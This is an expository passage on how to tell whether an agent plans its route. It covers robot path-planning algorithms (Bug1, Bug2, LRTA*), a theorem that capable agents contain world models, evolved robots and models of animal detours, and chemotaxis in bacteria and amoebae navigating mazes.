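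It matters who or what recomputes the numbers when the world changes. In the airport, the staff would have to renumber the gates. When an animal follows a scent, the air does this by carrying the scent around the new wall. In a robot, a planning algorithm usually does it. LaValle (2020) explains in *Feedback Plans as Navigation Functions* that the algorithm computes the values and the robot then uses them to choose its actions. According to *Computing navigation functions*, almost any search that works backward from the goal can compute them if it records the distance to the goal from each place it reaches.

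The recomputation can be small. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains that when a robot discovers a new obstacle, the planning algorithm D* keeps its old results and repairs only what has changed. For example, closing the upper exit of the pocket in the earlier grid changes the path distance of only four open squares, each by two steps. But an agent still has to work out which four, and an agent with a successor map can't do that just by seeing the new wall.

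### Reaching a target by touch

Some versions of boundary following reach the target whenever an open route exists. Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987), in *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, asked how little a robot needs to be certain of reaching its target. Their robot is a point on a flat surface with obstacles of any shape, each with an edge of finite length. It knows its own coordinates and the target's, detects an obstacle only by touching it, and can store a few numbers. It can move straight toward the target, follow an obstacle's edge, or stop.

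A robot that leaves an obstacle as soon as the way toward the target is clear can fail to reach the target. This rule looped forever on the grid, and Lumelsky and Stepanov (1986), in *Dynamic Path Planning for a Mobile Automaton with Limited Information*, drew a scene where the robot goes from one obstacle to the next, farther and farther from the target, and never comes back.

Their first reliable method, Bug1, is more cautious:

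1. Move straight toward the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
2. Follow the edge of the obstacle all the way around, back to the point where you hit it. Remember the point on the edge that is nearest to the target, and measure how far along the edge it lies in each direction.
3. Return to that nearest point by the shorter way and leave from there, straight toward the target. If the obstacle itself blocks the way at that point, the target is unreachable, so stop.

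The robot never returns to an obstacle it has left. It leaves from the point on the obstacle nearest to the target, then moves closer to the target before it can hit anything else. Every later hit is therefore closer to the target than any point on the old obstacle, so the robot can't hit that obstacle again. All the hits lie within the starting distance of the target, and that area contains only a finite number of obstacles, so the robot must eventually reach the target or find that it can't.

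The same argument limits the length of the path. Let D be the straight-line distance from start to target and pᵢ the perimeter of obstacle i. The straight parts of the path add up to no more than D. At each obstacle the robot walks once around the edge and then at most halfway around again, so the whole path is never longer than

D + 1.5 × Σ pᵢ,

where the sum covers the obstacles that lie at least partly within distance D of the target. If the only obstacle is a square building 10 meters on a side and the target is 30 meters from the start, the robot walks at most 90 meters.

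Bug1 includes one small comparison that looks like planning. Before the robot returns to the point on the edge nearest the target, it compares the lengths of the two routes along the edge and takes the shorter. A robot that always continued in the same direction would still reach the target, but the 1.5 in the formula for the maximum path length would become 2.

Bug2 is bolder. It imagines a line from the start to the target and follows that line until it hits an obstacle. Then it follows the edge, always turning the same way, until it meets the line again at a point closer to the target from which the way along the line is open. Its path is never longer than

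D + ½ × Σ nᵢpᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of times the line crosses the edge of obstacle i. For obstacles without hollows, nᵢ is 2, so the robot in the building example walks at most 70 meters. In a maze the line may cross the same wall many times, and the robot may walk the same stretch repeatedly. Lumelsky and Stepanov found Bug2 more "human", including in the way it sometimes gets lost in the woods.

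Kamon and Rivlin (1997), in *Sensory-Based Motion Planning with Global Proofs*, place this family of methods between purely reactive control and planning with a full model. The robot reacts to what it touches and stores just enough information about the wider scene to detect when it has gone in a circle. Reliable escape from an unfamiliar trap is therefore evidence that a system has a little memory, but not that it has a map.

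### When a long path counts against planning

Lumelsky and Stepanov also proved that no method can do much better without a map. However an algorithm works, there is some scene in which its path is at least

D + Σ pᵢ − δ,

where δ is as small as one likes. The proof lets an imaginary opponent design the scene after watching the robot. The opponent starts the robot at the closed end of a long corridor that opens away from the target. Once the robot has found its way out and reached the target, the opponent removes every piece of wall that the robot never touched. The robot's sensations would have been the same without those pieces, so it would have taken the same path.

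Suppose the robot followed one wall of the corridor for its whole length L. That wall stays, and its perimeter is about 2L because it is very thin. The robot walked L to get out of the corridor and at least L + D outside it to get back to the target, so its path was at least about D plus the perimeter. If the robot touched less of the wall, the opponent leaves less of it standing, and the path is still at least about D plus the perimeter of what remains.

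According to Lumelsky and Stepanov, the bound holds for any method that lacks complete information, however small the gap. This includes planners, because the opponent can put obstacles where the map is blank, even if the planner chooses perfectly among the routes the map shows. A long path is therefore evidence against planning only if the agent knew the layout beforehand. In an unfamiliar maze, a path twice as long as the shortest route may be the best that any agent could have guaranteed.

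The bounds of 1 and 1.5 times the perimeters left a gap. Kamon and Rivlin report that Sankaranarayanan and Vidyasagar later closed it for Bug-type methods, with a lower bound that one of their own algorithms attains. But perimeters can be misleading, because a target just behind a very long wall with a gap nearby has a short route and a huge perimeter. Gabriely and Rimon, in *Competitive Disconnection Detection in On-Line Mobile Robot Navigation*, therefore compare the path with the shortest route instead. For a disc-shaped robot of size w and a shortest route of length L, they give a worst case for every method without a map of at least about

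0.24 × L²/w.

For a robot half a meter in size and a shortest route of 20 meters, some layout will make the robot travel about 195 meters. Doubling the length of the shortest route quadruples this worst-case distance.

Their own method, CBUG, runs Bug1 inside an imaginary ellipse around the start and the target, and doubles the ellipse's area whenever it finds no route to the target inside it. They prove that the length of CBUG's path also grows no faster than the square of L. *Multidimensional online robot motion* questions one step of that proof, because a very winding path can be much longer than one would expect from the area it sweeps. This objection applies to CBUG's performance and doesn't affect the lower bound.

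These guarantees depend on a flat surface. On a plane, a robot that meets an obstacle can only go left or right, and both directions follow the same closed edge. In three dimensions there are infinitely many ways around, and following a surface is no longer a complete search. *Multidimensional online robot motion* proves that in three or more dimensions, no method without a map can keep its path length within any fixed function of the shortest route's length. The proof uses narrow parallel corridors, packed closely together, with all but one blocked, so the robot may have to try them all. A long path through an unfamiliar maze is therefore even weaker evidence against planning for a fish or a drone moving in three dimensions than for a rat on a floor.

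The Bug robots also need information about where the target is. Bug1 needs only the target's direction and distance, but it can't search for a target whose location is unknown. The one exception is finding the way out of a maze. Lumelsky and Stepanov point out that a robot given a target infinitely far away in some direction will find an exit if there is one. An animal that escapes from an unfamiliar enclosure may be doing no more than this.

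### Filling a trap by changing the estimates

A different kind of agent gets out of traps by changing the numbers it follows. In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Korf described a method called Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*. The name comes from A*, a standard planning algorithm that ranks partial routes by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. LRTA* doesn't wait for a complete route. The agent stores an estimate h(s) of the distance from each place s to the target, often starting with the distance that ignores walls. In the simplest version, it looks at the neighboring places s′ before each move and updates the estimate for its own place:

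h(s) ← the larger of h(s) and 1 + min h(s′).

Then it moves to the neighbor with the lowest estimate.

In one example, an agent starts at R, next to the back wall of a dead-end corridor, and the exit is at O. The target is just beyond the back wall, so the estimates decrease toward it. When two neighbors are equally good, the agent picks the one nearer the wall, which is the worst way to break ties in this corridor.

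```
                  way out          back wall
                     O    P    Q    R
at the start         5    4    3    2
after 3 moves        5    4    5    6
after 9 moves        5    6    7    8
```

At R, the only neighbor is Q, with estimate 3. The agent raises R from 2 to 4 and moves to Q. Both of Q's neighbors have estimate 4, so the agent raises Q to 5 and goes back to R. It raises R to 6 and returns to Q. Now P is the lowest neighbor, so the agent moves there, turns back once more, and leaves on its ninth move. By then it has raised the estimates enough that they slope down toward the way out.

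When put back at R, the agent leaves in three moves, but it would have done so the first time too if it had broken ties the other way. A single quick escape is therefore not evidence that the agent has a map.

LRTA* provably reaches the target in any finite maze if its estimates start no higher than the true path distances. The updates never push the estimates above those distances, because a place's true distance is also one more than that of its best neighbor. The estimates can therefore rise only a limited number of times. After the last rise, each move leads to a place with a lower estimate, and that can't continue forever without reaching the target.

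The same reasoning limits the number of moves on the first trial. Take the sum of all the stored estimates and leave out the one for the agent's present place. Each move raises this total by at least 1. The number of moves is therefore at most

h₀(start) + Σ [d(s) − h₀(s)],

where h₀ is the initial estimate, d is the true path distance and the sum covers all places. The cost of the first trial depends on how wrong the agent's estimates were, added up over the maze. For the pocket on the earlier grid, starting with city-block distances, the limit is 85 moves, compared with 11 for a planner.

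LRTA* falls between feedback and planning. Unlike a feedback rule, it predicts where each single move would lead and compares the results. But it compares stored numbers for neighboring places rather than sequences of actions, and the simplest version looks only one move ahead. Korf's method also allows the agent to look further ahead before each move. It then compares short sequences of actions, which makes it a planner over that distance, so there is no sharp point at which feedback becomes planning.

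Changes to the maze show the difference more clearly than traps do. An added wall can only make true distances longer, so the old estimates remain safe and the agent fills the new trap as it did the old one, by going back and forth in it. An opened wall is harder for the agent because the estimates near the shortcut may now be too high, and it may keep using the long way without ever trying the short one. If the target moves, the estimates the agent raised for the old target are useless, and it has to start again. A planner that is given the change adjusts immediately in all three cases.

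### Moves that cannot be undone

All these methods learn by going the wrong way and coming back. Bug1 walks around the whole obstacle before it decides where to leave. LRTA* needs the target to be reachable from every place it might enter, because otherwise the true distance there is infinite and its estimates rise forever. Even noisy ascent needs to be able to try again after a wrong move.

An experimenter can prevent an agent from undoing a wrong choice. Suppose a room has two doors that lock behind the agent, one leading to the target and the other to a closed room, and the agent can see the layout beyond both before it chooses. An agent that learns only by trying has to guess. If there are five such choices in a row, with the correct side chosen at random each time, an agent that guesses gets through all five about once in 32 attempts. Box-pushing puzzles use the same idea, since a box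 pushed into a corner usually can't be moved out.

If the wrong door always looks like a trap, an agent can pass the test just by avoiding narrow or dark places, so the target should sometimes be behind the door that looks worse. Irreversible moves exclude rules that correct their mistakes as they go. Even with both precautions, an agent that already has correct values for every place will choose the right door without planning.

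### Stored answers to every test

Passing behavioral tests cannot by itself prove that an agent plans, because the agent could be looking up stored answers. Suppose a maze has 10 walls that the experimenter can put in or take out, and 30 places where the target might be. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 layouts and 1,024 × 30 = 30,720 combinations of layout and target. For each combination, someone could work out the best move from every place and write it in a table. An agent that sees the walls, is told where the target is and reads its next move from the table would pass every test in this maze, including those with new walls, moved targets and doors that lock. It would make the correct first move every time without ever comparing two routes.

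Such a table is small. With 33 places, it holds about a million moves. Each move is one of four directions and takes two bits to store, so the table takes up about 250 kilobytes. A longer list of tests doesn't help in principle, because a table can be made for any finite list.

In practice, though, the number of layouts soon becomes too large for a table. With 60 removable walls, there are more than a billion billion layouts, and no animal or computer could store a separate answer for each. If the experimenter draws layouts at random, an agent that has stored answers for half of them and has an even chance of guessing the first move in the rest would choose correctly 75 percent of the time. It would get 20 choices right in a row only about three times in a thousand. Ruling out a table therefore depends on how much the agent can store and what it has met before, as well as on its choices.

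The large number of possible layouts rules out memorized answers, but it doesn't prove planning. A compact rule such as boundary following can work in many layouts without needing much storage. The wrong choices built into each layout have to rule out such rules one by one.

### What a capable agent must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem about what must be true of any agent that succeeds at a wide enough range of goals. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. Goals can be sequences, such as "reach this place, then that one", or alternatives, such as "do either this or that". A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

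Richens and colleagues prove that an outsider can then work out how the environment behaves just from the agent's choices. Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The outsider's estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If P is one half and the agent may fall short of the best possible chance of success by up to 10 percent, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and at most 0.075 for goals of depth 101. In a maze where each move has a fixed result, P is always 0 or 1, so the bound on the error is zero and the maze can be recovered exactly from the agent's choices.

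The method offers the agent choices between two goals that can't both come true. For example, if a door sometimes sticks, the outsider asks the agent to commit either to opening it more than 30 times in 100 tries or to opening it 30 times or fewer. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. The outsider then varies the number 30 and learns how often the door opens from the point where the agent switches goals. In experiments, the models that Richens and colleagues recovered became more accurate as their agents learned to handle deeper goals, even when the agents fell well short of what the theorem requires.

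The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed rules, and an agent that can observe all of the environment and reach every state from every other. The last assumption rules out irreversible moves, so the theorem doesn't cover a maze with doors that lock permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can observe only part of their environment.

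Richens and colleagues also prove that an observer can infer nothing useful about the transition probabilities from the choices of an agent that is perfect only at goals it must reach with its very next move. For agents that can handle only goals of depth 1, such as "get to this place eventually", the main theorem gives no useful bound. The four tests ordinarily use depth-1 goals, with one target at a time. To apply the theorem, an experimenter would have to set goals involving sequences and alternatives too, and few animals can follow such instructions.

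Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent searches through a model when it acts. It shows that an outsider can calculate a model from the agent's choices. A large enough table of correct moves would produce the same choices, and therefore the same model. Richens and colleagues stress that their result holds whatever the agent's design or training, so it can't be used to tell one design from another. Someone must have put the information about the maze into the table, perhaps by planning, but that could have happened long before the test. To show that the agent works out its route as it acts, an experimenter needs other evidence, such as how long the agent takes to choose or what happens when something disturbs its internal workings just before it moves.

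## Robots and simulated animals that pass detour tests without planning

Researchers can check whether a test requires planning by building a machine that can't plan and giving it the test. If the machine passes, passing doesn't prove planning. The table of stored moves is a theoretical example of such a machine, but nobody expects a chick to store a million moves. A small controller with a few sensors and connections is a more plausible alternative to planning as an explanation of an animal's behavior.

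### Robots in a detour box built for chicks

Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995), in *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, put two-day-old chicks in a closed corridor with a small window at one end. Through the window, a chick could see a red object on which it had imprinted. To reach the object, the chick had to move away from the window, leave through one of two openings halfway along the corridor, and choose one of four opaque compartments without seeing the object. Only two of the compartments led to it. The chicks tended to turn in the correct direction, and Regolin and colleagues concluded that they remembered where the object was relative to their own bodies.

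In 1999 Richard Walker and Orazio Miglino gave the same task to simulated robots. They designed the controller so that it could not store a map or the target's position, and they matched the simulated sensors and motors to measurements from a physical robot. They produced the behavior through artificial evolution, which starts with controllers with random connections, scores each one, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats this over many generations. Walker and Miglino rewarded both exploration and successful detours.

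According to Kabadayi and colleagues, 22 of the 24 robots chose a correct compartment, which was similar to the chicks' performance. A group of 24 robots choosing at random would do that well only about once in 56,000 times. Kabadayi and colleagues attribute the success to exploration, sensory feedback and the physical constraints of the box.

The box could help by giving the robot a wall to follow. Suppose the corridor runs north, with the window at its north end. A robot at the window turns south and keeps the west wall on its right. When it reaches the opening, it turns right around the end of the wall, then right again, and heads north toward the target along the outside of the corridor. If it keeps the east wall on its left instead, two left turns bring it to the correct compartment on the other side. It doesn't need to remember the target, because the wall stays on the same side of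 its body throughout. This rule would be enough, though the evolved robots may have done something different.

The chicks' behavior fits the rule too. Regolin and colleagues found that whether a chick turned left or right depended on which way it had turned before. A chick that remembered the object's position would do this, but so would one that repeated its last turn. An extra bend in the passage could separate the two explanations by making a repeated turn lead away from the object. The robots' task also left out the unsensed-target test, since the target stayed where they had last detected it and they never had to respond to information that it had moved.

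Because the robots chose correctly 92 percent of the time, a single correct choice is only weak evidence for planning over the robots' kind of control. If a planner would choose correctly 95 percent of the time, one correct choice multiplies the odds in favor of planning by only about 1.03. If guessing were the only alternative, it would multiply them by 1.9. But the robots' success doesn't show that chicks lack a memory of the target, because different mechanisms can produce the same choices.

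As with the table of stored moves, any comparison happened before the test, when evolution selected the controllers that did well. An animal's inherited reflexes could have arisen in a similar way.

Ponticorvo, Walker and Miglino (2007), in *Evolutionary Robotics as a Tool to Investigate Spatial Cognition*, extend the argument to other classic animal experiments. They report that controllers with no room for a cognitive map, meaning an internal layout of places, can accurately reproduce the animals' behavior. LibreTexts' *Reorientation without Representation* describes a related example, a robot that goes straight from sensing to acting and handles a task where disoriented animals must find their bearings. Ponticorvo and colleagues suggest that coordinated sensing and movement may be enough when the environment constrains the agent. A box with two openings and four compartments constrains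 an agent much more than an open field with scattered walls does, so success in the box doesn't guarantee success in the field.

### Memory that need not record the target's position

A robot can have some memory without storing its target's location. Miglino, Denaro and colleagues (1998), in *Detour behavior in evolving robots*, simulated a small wheeled robot called Khepera that could lose sight of its target while going around an obstacle. They evolved some neural networks with memory units and some without. The networks with memory units did better, which seems to support the idea that the robot kept a representation of the target.

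Miglino and colleagues give a simpler explanation, in which the memory units supply a changing signal from inside the network. This signal lets the robot keep making suitable movements when its sensors receive nothing. Without it, nothing would drive the next part of the detour.

For example, suppose a unit's signal starts at 1 when the target disappears and fades by a tenth of its current value at each step. If the robot turns while the signal is above 0.5, it turns for seven steps and then drives straight. The signal indicates roughly how long ago the target disappeared, but not how far away it was. In a box of the right size, turning for seven steps may be exactly what the robot needs to pass the detour test.

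An experimenter could look for such a timer by lengthening the obstacle after the target has gone out of sight. A robot that relies on the timer would turn too early, while one that remembers the target's position and tracks its own movement could still head for the right place. A harder test would be to move the target and tell the robot where it is now, because a timer stores no target position to update. Miglino and colleagues' detour task does not require a robot to remember the target's position or update it.

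### A frog, a worm and a fence

A model gives better evidence about an animal if it reproduces the animal's failures as well as its successes. *Towards the Self-constructive Brain* (Corbacho, 2018) describes experiments in which frogs saw a worm through a fence of upright stakes. When the fence was 10 cm wide, they went around it without training. When it was 20 cm wide, they went straight up to it and pushed repeatedly at the stakes in front of the worm. After several trials, they learned to sidestep around the wide fence.

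Fernando Corbacho and Michael Arbib explained the difference with a feedback rule. In their model, the frog has a map of possible headings. The model adds attraction to headings near the worm's direction and subtracts it from headings that the fence blocks, and the frog takes the heading with the highest total. This resembles the previous section's potential field, with directions in place of positions. Arbib and Donald House had earlier used similar ideas to model the toad detours that the biologist Thomas Collett had studied.

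A small calculation shows how width can matter. Let the field at an angle θ from the worm be

F(θ) = A × exp(−θ²/2σ²) − B,

where A is the strength of the worm's attraction, σ is how widely it spreads and B is the fence's repulsion, which counts only where the fence is in the way. For illustration, take A = 1, B = 0.6 and σ = 30 degrees, and put the frog 10 cm from the middle of the fence.

| Width of fence | Angle to its end | Field straight ahead | Field just past the end | Frog's heading |
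|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 27° | 0.40 | 0.68 | Around the end |
| 20 cm | 45° | 0.40 | 0.32 | Into the fence |

The attraction toward the worm reaches past the end of the narrow fence but has mostly faded by the end of the wide one. The frog follows this attraction around the narrow fence without working out that the route is open, and following it also makes the frog push at the wide fence.

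The calculation also reproduces a common finding about distance. Kabadayi and colleagues report that detours become easier for chickens, dogs, toads, monkeys and human infants when the goal is farther away. Many researchers take this to mean that a nearby goal is harder to resist, so the animal needs more self-control. Suppose the worm's attraction falls from 1 to 0.8 because the worm is farther behind the 20 cm fence. The field straight ahead drops to 0.20, but the field past the end of the fence drops only to 0.26. The frog now goes around, although the model has no mechanism for holding back an impulse.

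*Towards the Self-constructive Brain* calls the account plausible, but a modeler who already knows that frogs pass at 10 cm and fail at 20 cm can choose fields that reproduce those results, so the match may be weak evidence. Miglino, Gigliotta and colleagues argue in *Artificial organisms as tools for the development of psychological theory* (2007) that artificial organisms built after the observations can confirm or simulate a theory but do not help to build one. The researchers instead put a theory of the psychologist Edward Tolman into a simulated robot, predicted its behavior and then ran experiments to test the predictions.

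The frog model could be checked in the same way. If the model frog starts 20 cm from the wide fence, the ends are 27 degrees to either side, as they were for the narrow fence at 10 cm. With the numbers above, the model frog should set off around the end. A planner that knows both fences are solid should go around from either distance.

### What the model frog learns by practice

After practice, the model is no longer a simple feedback rule. At first, when the simulated frog bumps into the wide fence, a reflex makes it sidestep. After several sidesteps it reaches the end of the fence, and the worm appears in the open. The model links the sidestepping to this unexpected change in its map of headings. It links events that repeatedly follow one another after a steady delay.

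Corbacho's model then builds two components. One predicts how the map of headings will look after a sidestep, given the current map and the sight of the fence. The other takes the goal map, in which the worm is directly ahead and in reach, and produces the sidestep that should lead to it. On the next trial, the frog starts sidestepping as soon as it sees the fence and the worm.

This is still not planning as defined here, because the frog doesn't predict and compare the results of going left, going right and waiting. The second component chooses the sidestep directly, and the first makes its prediction alongside the action. The frog uses the difference between the predicted and actual maps to improve future predictions, and the difference between the wanted and actual maps to improve future actions.

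In the model, activity that represents the worm in the open appears before the frog gets there. A scientist who recorded similar activity in a real frog might interpret it as planning, but in the model it accompanies a choice that another component has already made. Anticipatory activity alone therefore doesn't show that an animal compared routes.

Learning to detour may not require prediction. Kabadayi and colleagues describe an older model by the psychologist Clark Hull, in which each failed attempt weakens the tendency to go straight ahead. Suppose the tendency to go straight starts at 10, the tendency to go around is 6, and each bump lowers the first by 1. After five bumps, the tendency to go straight has fallen to 5, so the animal goes around. Christian Balkenius later proposed a similar model for robots. These models explain gradual improvement well, but Kabadayi and colleagues note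 that some animals improve suddenly after one success and others do well on the first trial. Sudden improvement fits Corbacho's model better, though it could also happen because the animal has become less afraid of a new place.

The simulated frog succeeded with the same 20 cm fence it had practiced on, so it never took the new-layout test. The real frogs could also see the worm between the stakes, so neither they nor the model faced a target that had moved out of sight.

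### People steering toward a goal

People's choice between two ways around an obstacle can also come from a sum of pulls and pushes. In 2003 the psychologists Brett Fajen and William Warren proposed such a model after studying how volunteers walked toward a goal in virtual reality. The model gives the change in a walker's turning speed:

φ″ = −b φ′ − k (φ − G)(e^(−c₁d) + c₂) + K (φ − O) e^(−c₃|φ − O|) e^(−c₄r).

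φ is the walker's heading, φ′ is how fast the heading is changing, and φ″ is how fast φ′ is changing. G and O are the directions of the goal and the obstacle, d and r are their distances, and the remaining letters are constants. The first term damps the turning so that the walker doesn't swing from side to side. The second turns the walker toward the goal, more strongly when the goal is closer or at a larger angle from the heading. The third turns the walker away from the obstacle and weakens quickly with the obstacle's distance and its angle from the heading.

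Suppose a person starts walking straight ahead, with a post 4 meters away and 2 degrees to the right, and the goal 8 meters away and 10 degrees to the right. Fajen and Warren's values for walkers include k = 7.5, c₁ = c₂ = 0.4, K = 198, c₃ = 6.5 and c₄ = 0.8, with angles in radians. The goal pulls the walker to the right with a strength of 0.58, and the post pushes to the left with a strength of 0.22, so the walker's heading swings across the post and the walker sets off to pass it on the right. If the goal is only 3 degrees to the right, its pull falls to 0.17, which is weaker than the post's push, and the walker sets off to the left.

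In the model, the walker's route comes from two forces acting at every step, though an observer could easily say that the walker weighed the two routes and picked one. This supports the claim that people don't need to plan to make this sort of choice, but it doesn't show that they never do. A person may plan the general route and leave the steering to feedback.

The model is also limited because it treats each obstacle as a point. A modeler has to represent a wall as a row of points, and the total push depends on how many there are. In 2011 Mehdi Moussaïd, Dirk Helbing and Guy Theraulaz argued more broadly that pedestrian models that add up separate forces become unreliable when many people interact. In their own model, a walker judges how far they could go in each direction before a collision and takes the direction that would bring them closest to their destination. The walker predicts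 and compares outcomes, but each option is a single straight walk, so they still can't plan a route with several turns.

Fajen and Warren's volunteers steered around obstacles toward a goal they could see. They were not given the trap test. Fajen and Warren's steering model would probably fail that test in a deep pocket, because its goal term would keep turning the walker back toward the goal. The volunteers also did not have to use information about a goal that had moved out of sight.

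### A robot that needed to look ahead

Simple control fails some detour tasks that added look-ahead can solve. In *Closed-loop Multi-step Planning*, Lafratta, Porr and colleagues (2024) compared five ways of controlling the same small wheeled robot, which measured the distance to nearby objects with a laser. Under the simplest control, which was reactive, the robot turned away from obstacles and toward targets, one action at a time. It simulated its current action a short way ahead to spot a collision, so it predicted slightly more than a pure feedback rule, but it never compared sequences of actions.

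The other four versions planned. They simulated sequences of driving straight and turning left or right, stored the outcomes, and chose a sequence by its estimated penalty. The penalty rose when a simulated action ended in a collision or far from the target. The robot had to finish this within 100 milliseconds, the time between updates to its motors.

In one task the robot had to avoid a dead end, with no target beyond it. It ran three times from each of three starting points. The reactive robot drove into the dead end and turned away when it came within half a meter of the walls, while all four planning versions avoided it.

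In the second task, an obstacle stood between the robot and a target 1 meter ahead on a walled track. The reactive robot did not reach the target. The simplest planner also failed, because all seven outcomes it simulated ended in collisions. Although it was planning, its possible actions did not include the one it needed, stopping partway and turning, because each simulated straight drive continued until something stopped it.

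The three fuller planners succeeded. One divided every straight drive into 27 cm steps, evaluated about 34 outcomes on average, and took 62 milliseconds. Another divided a drive only after a simulated collision, so it evaluated fewer outcomes, about 24, and took 45 milliseconds. The third also kept accounting for an obstacle as long as it might block the way to the target, and took 51 milliseconds.

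A planner can also depend on a convenient layout, and the walls helped one of these planners much as they could help the robots in the chicks' box. The version that divided drives only after a collision found its route because one simulated drive hit the side of the track. Lafratta and colleagues point out that this version would have failed if there had been no side walls and no limit on how far each simulated drive could run.

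The reactive robot's failure is evidence against its particular rule, but other rules without planning might still succeed. To show that the task requires planning, an experimenter would also have to rule out boundary-following methods such as Bug1.

The target in this task stayed at known coordinates, so the robots never took the unsensed-target test. Their look-ahead was also short, because each simulated action stopped at 1 meter and the robot ignored laser readings from farther away. Even the best planner might drive into a dead end several meters deep, since it could look open from the entrance.

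## Single cells and slime moulds in mazes

Single cells have no nervous system, yet some find their way through mazes. By changing a cell's chemistry or the fluid around it, biologists can often work out the rule the cell follows. They can then build a maze in which that rule should fail.

### A swimmer with four seconds of memory

*E. coli* tumbles less often while the signal it senses is improving. According to *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis*, the cell weighs what it sensed in the past second against what it sensed in the 3 seconds before that. Roughly, it responds to

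(average signal over the past second) − (average signal over the 3 seconds before).

The cell doesn't pick a good direction after a tumble, but when it happens to get one, it keeps to it for longer.

Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, revealed this comparison by removing the gradient. They suddenly switched *Salmonella*, which steers in a similar way, from one uniform concentration of attractant to another. The cells tumbled after a drop in concentration and swam unusually smoothly after a rise. An experimenter who knows the rule can therefore make the cells behave as if they were approaching food, even though no direction is better than any other.

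The bias is weak. *Biased reorientation in the chemotaxis of peritrichous bacteria Salmonella enterica serovar Typhimurium* cites earlier studies of many cells in which runs toward an attractant lasted about 1.5 times as long as runs away from it. Among 23 cells tracked one at a time, some showed no difference. If a cell alternated between swimming straight toward the food for 1.2 seconds and straight away from it for 0.8 seconds, with a 0.1-second tumble after each run, it would gain 0.4 seconds' worth of swimming every 2.2 seconds. It would therefore approach the food at about 18 percent of its swimming speed.

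This is noisy ascent, and it has the same weaknesses as on the grid. To leave a deep pocket, the cell has to swim away from the food for several runs, but its rule tends to cut those runs short. With only four seconds of memory, it also can't keep track of which parts of the pocket it has already tried. Cheng (2022) says in *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* that such organisms orient rather than navigate, since any better place will do.

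A bacterium may get past an obstacle without the help of its random turns, called tumbles. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal chemotactic navigation in disordered landscapes*, filmed *E. coli* in agar gel, whose pores trap cells briefly. They attached a fluorescent dye to the flagella, the rotating threads that drive the cell, to distinguish tumbling cells from trapped cells whose flagella were still driving them forward. Most trapped cells got free without tumbling and continued in nearly the same direction. Unlike a rigid wall, the gel gives way or lets cells slip around it.

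Bai and colleagues also let the bacteria evolve for about 500 generations, each time moving cells from the front of the spreading colony to a fresh plate. The colonies spread faster, and in denser gel the cells evolved shorter runs. Shorter runs help there because traps interrupt long runs more often than short ones, and the cell steers only by lengthening runs in a good direction. If a trap stops the cell after 1 second of swimming on average, runs of 1.2 and 0.8 seconds shrink to 0.55 and 0.44, a difference of 0.10 seconds. Runs three times as long shrink to 0.78 and 0.71, a difference of only 0.08. Very short runs also work poorly, because the cell hardly gets anywhere between tumbles. The colonies became better at crossing obstacles largely by adjusting the length of their runs.

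### Cells that make the gradient they follow

The bacteria in the gel made their own gradient by eating the nutrient around them. In a maze, this can look very much like foresight. Tweedy, Thomason and colleagues (2020) studied *Dictyostelium* in *Seeing around corners*. This soil amoeba crawls toward a chemical called cAMP and also breaks it down with an enzyme on its surface. It can detect a difference of about 1 percent between the amounts of attractant bound to its front and rear receptors. This sensitivity is too coarse for following an ordinary fixed gradient over more than about a millimeter.

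Tweedy and colleagues filled their mazes evenly with attractant, so there was no gradient at first. The cells broke down the attractant around themselves while more diffused in from the channel ahead. This made the concentration higher in front of the cells than behind them, and the gradient moved forward with the cells.

Suppose one branch of a junction leads to a large reservoir of attractant and the other is a short dead end. Attractant diffuses out of both branches toward the approaching cells, which break it down. The dead end holds little attractant, which soon runs out, while the reservoir keeps supplying the open branch. By the time the cells arrive, the concentration is higher in the open branch, so they turn that way without any cell having entered the dead end.

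The dead end has to be short enough to drain in time. In simulations, fewer than 10 percent of cells entered dead ends shorter than 250 micrometers, but 40 percent entered those longer than 600. Draining time grows with the square of the length, so a 600-micrometer dead end takes nearly six times as long to drain as a 250-micrometer one.

Real cells behaved in much the same way. Tweedy and colleagues built three mazes with the same correct path but different dead ends, and used mutant amoebas that could not make cAMP and so could not use it to signal to each other. Most cells avoided short dead ends, but many entered dead ends as long as the correct branches. Later choices improved as these dead ends ran out of attractant. Mouse pancreatic cancer cells, which break down a different attractant, showed the same trend.

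The main control replaced cAMP with a similar attractant that the cells could not break down, and the cells made almost no progress. Cells that navigated by following walls should have done equally well with either chemical.

Other results are also better explained by the draining of attractant than by a map. In a simulated maze with two equally good branches, the cells split between them more evenly than random choice would produce, because the more crowded branch drained faster and attracted fewer newcomers. Slower simulated cells chose more accurately because the dead ends had longer to drain. The cancer cells took about two days to get through a maze that the amoebas solved in two hours, yet chose no better. Tweedy and colleagues predicted that the cancer cells' attractant must diffuse about a twentieth as fast as cAMP, and measured a rate of about a tenth. The speed of diffusion would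 not matter to an agent that chose its route from a map.

The rule is a version of spreading-field ascent in which the cells shape the field by consuming it. Like spreading-field ascent on the grid, it can pass every test except the unsensed-target test.

### Mirages

These cells steer by how fast attractant arrives from each side, and it can arrive faster from a dead end that soon branches or widens. Tweedy and colleagues called this effect a chemotactic mirage and built 16 mazes to produce it. In each, a path of about 800 micrometers joined the cells' starting well to the large reservoir. Partway along, a side channel led to a small well of attractant with no way out. The distance to the junction and the length of the side channel could each be 150, 300, 450 or 600 micrometers.

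When the approach and the side channel were both 150 micrometers long, more cells went into the dead end than toward the reservoir, and this bias lasted through the hour of observation. The side well was close, and the cells had had little time to drain it. With a 450-micrometer approach and the same side channel, some cells entered the dead end and then turned back. When both lengths were 600 micrometers, the cells overwhelmingly went toward the reservoir. Among dead ends that opened into a well, short ones were therefore the most misleading, although short dead ends had been the easiest to avoid when they were plain channels.

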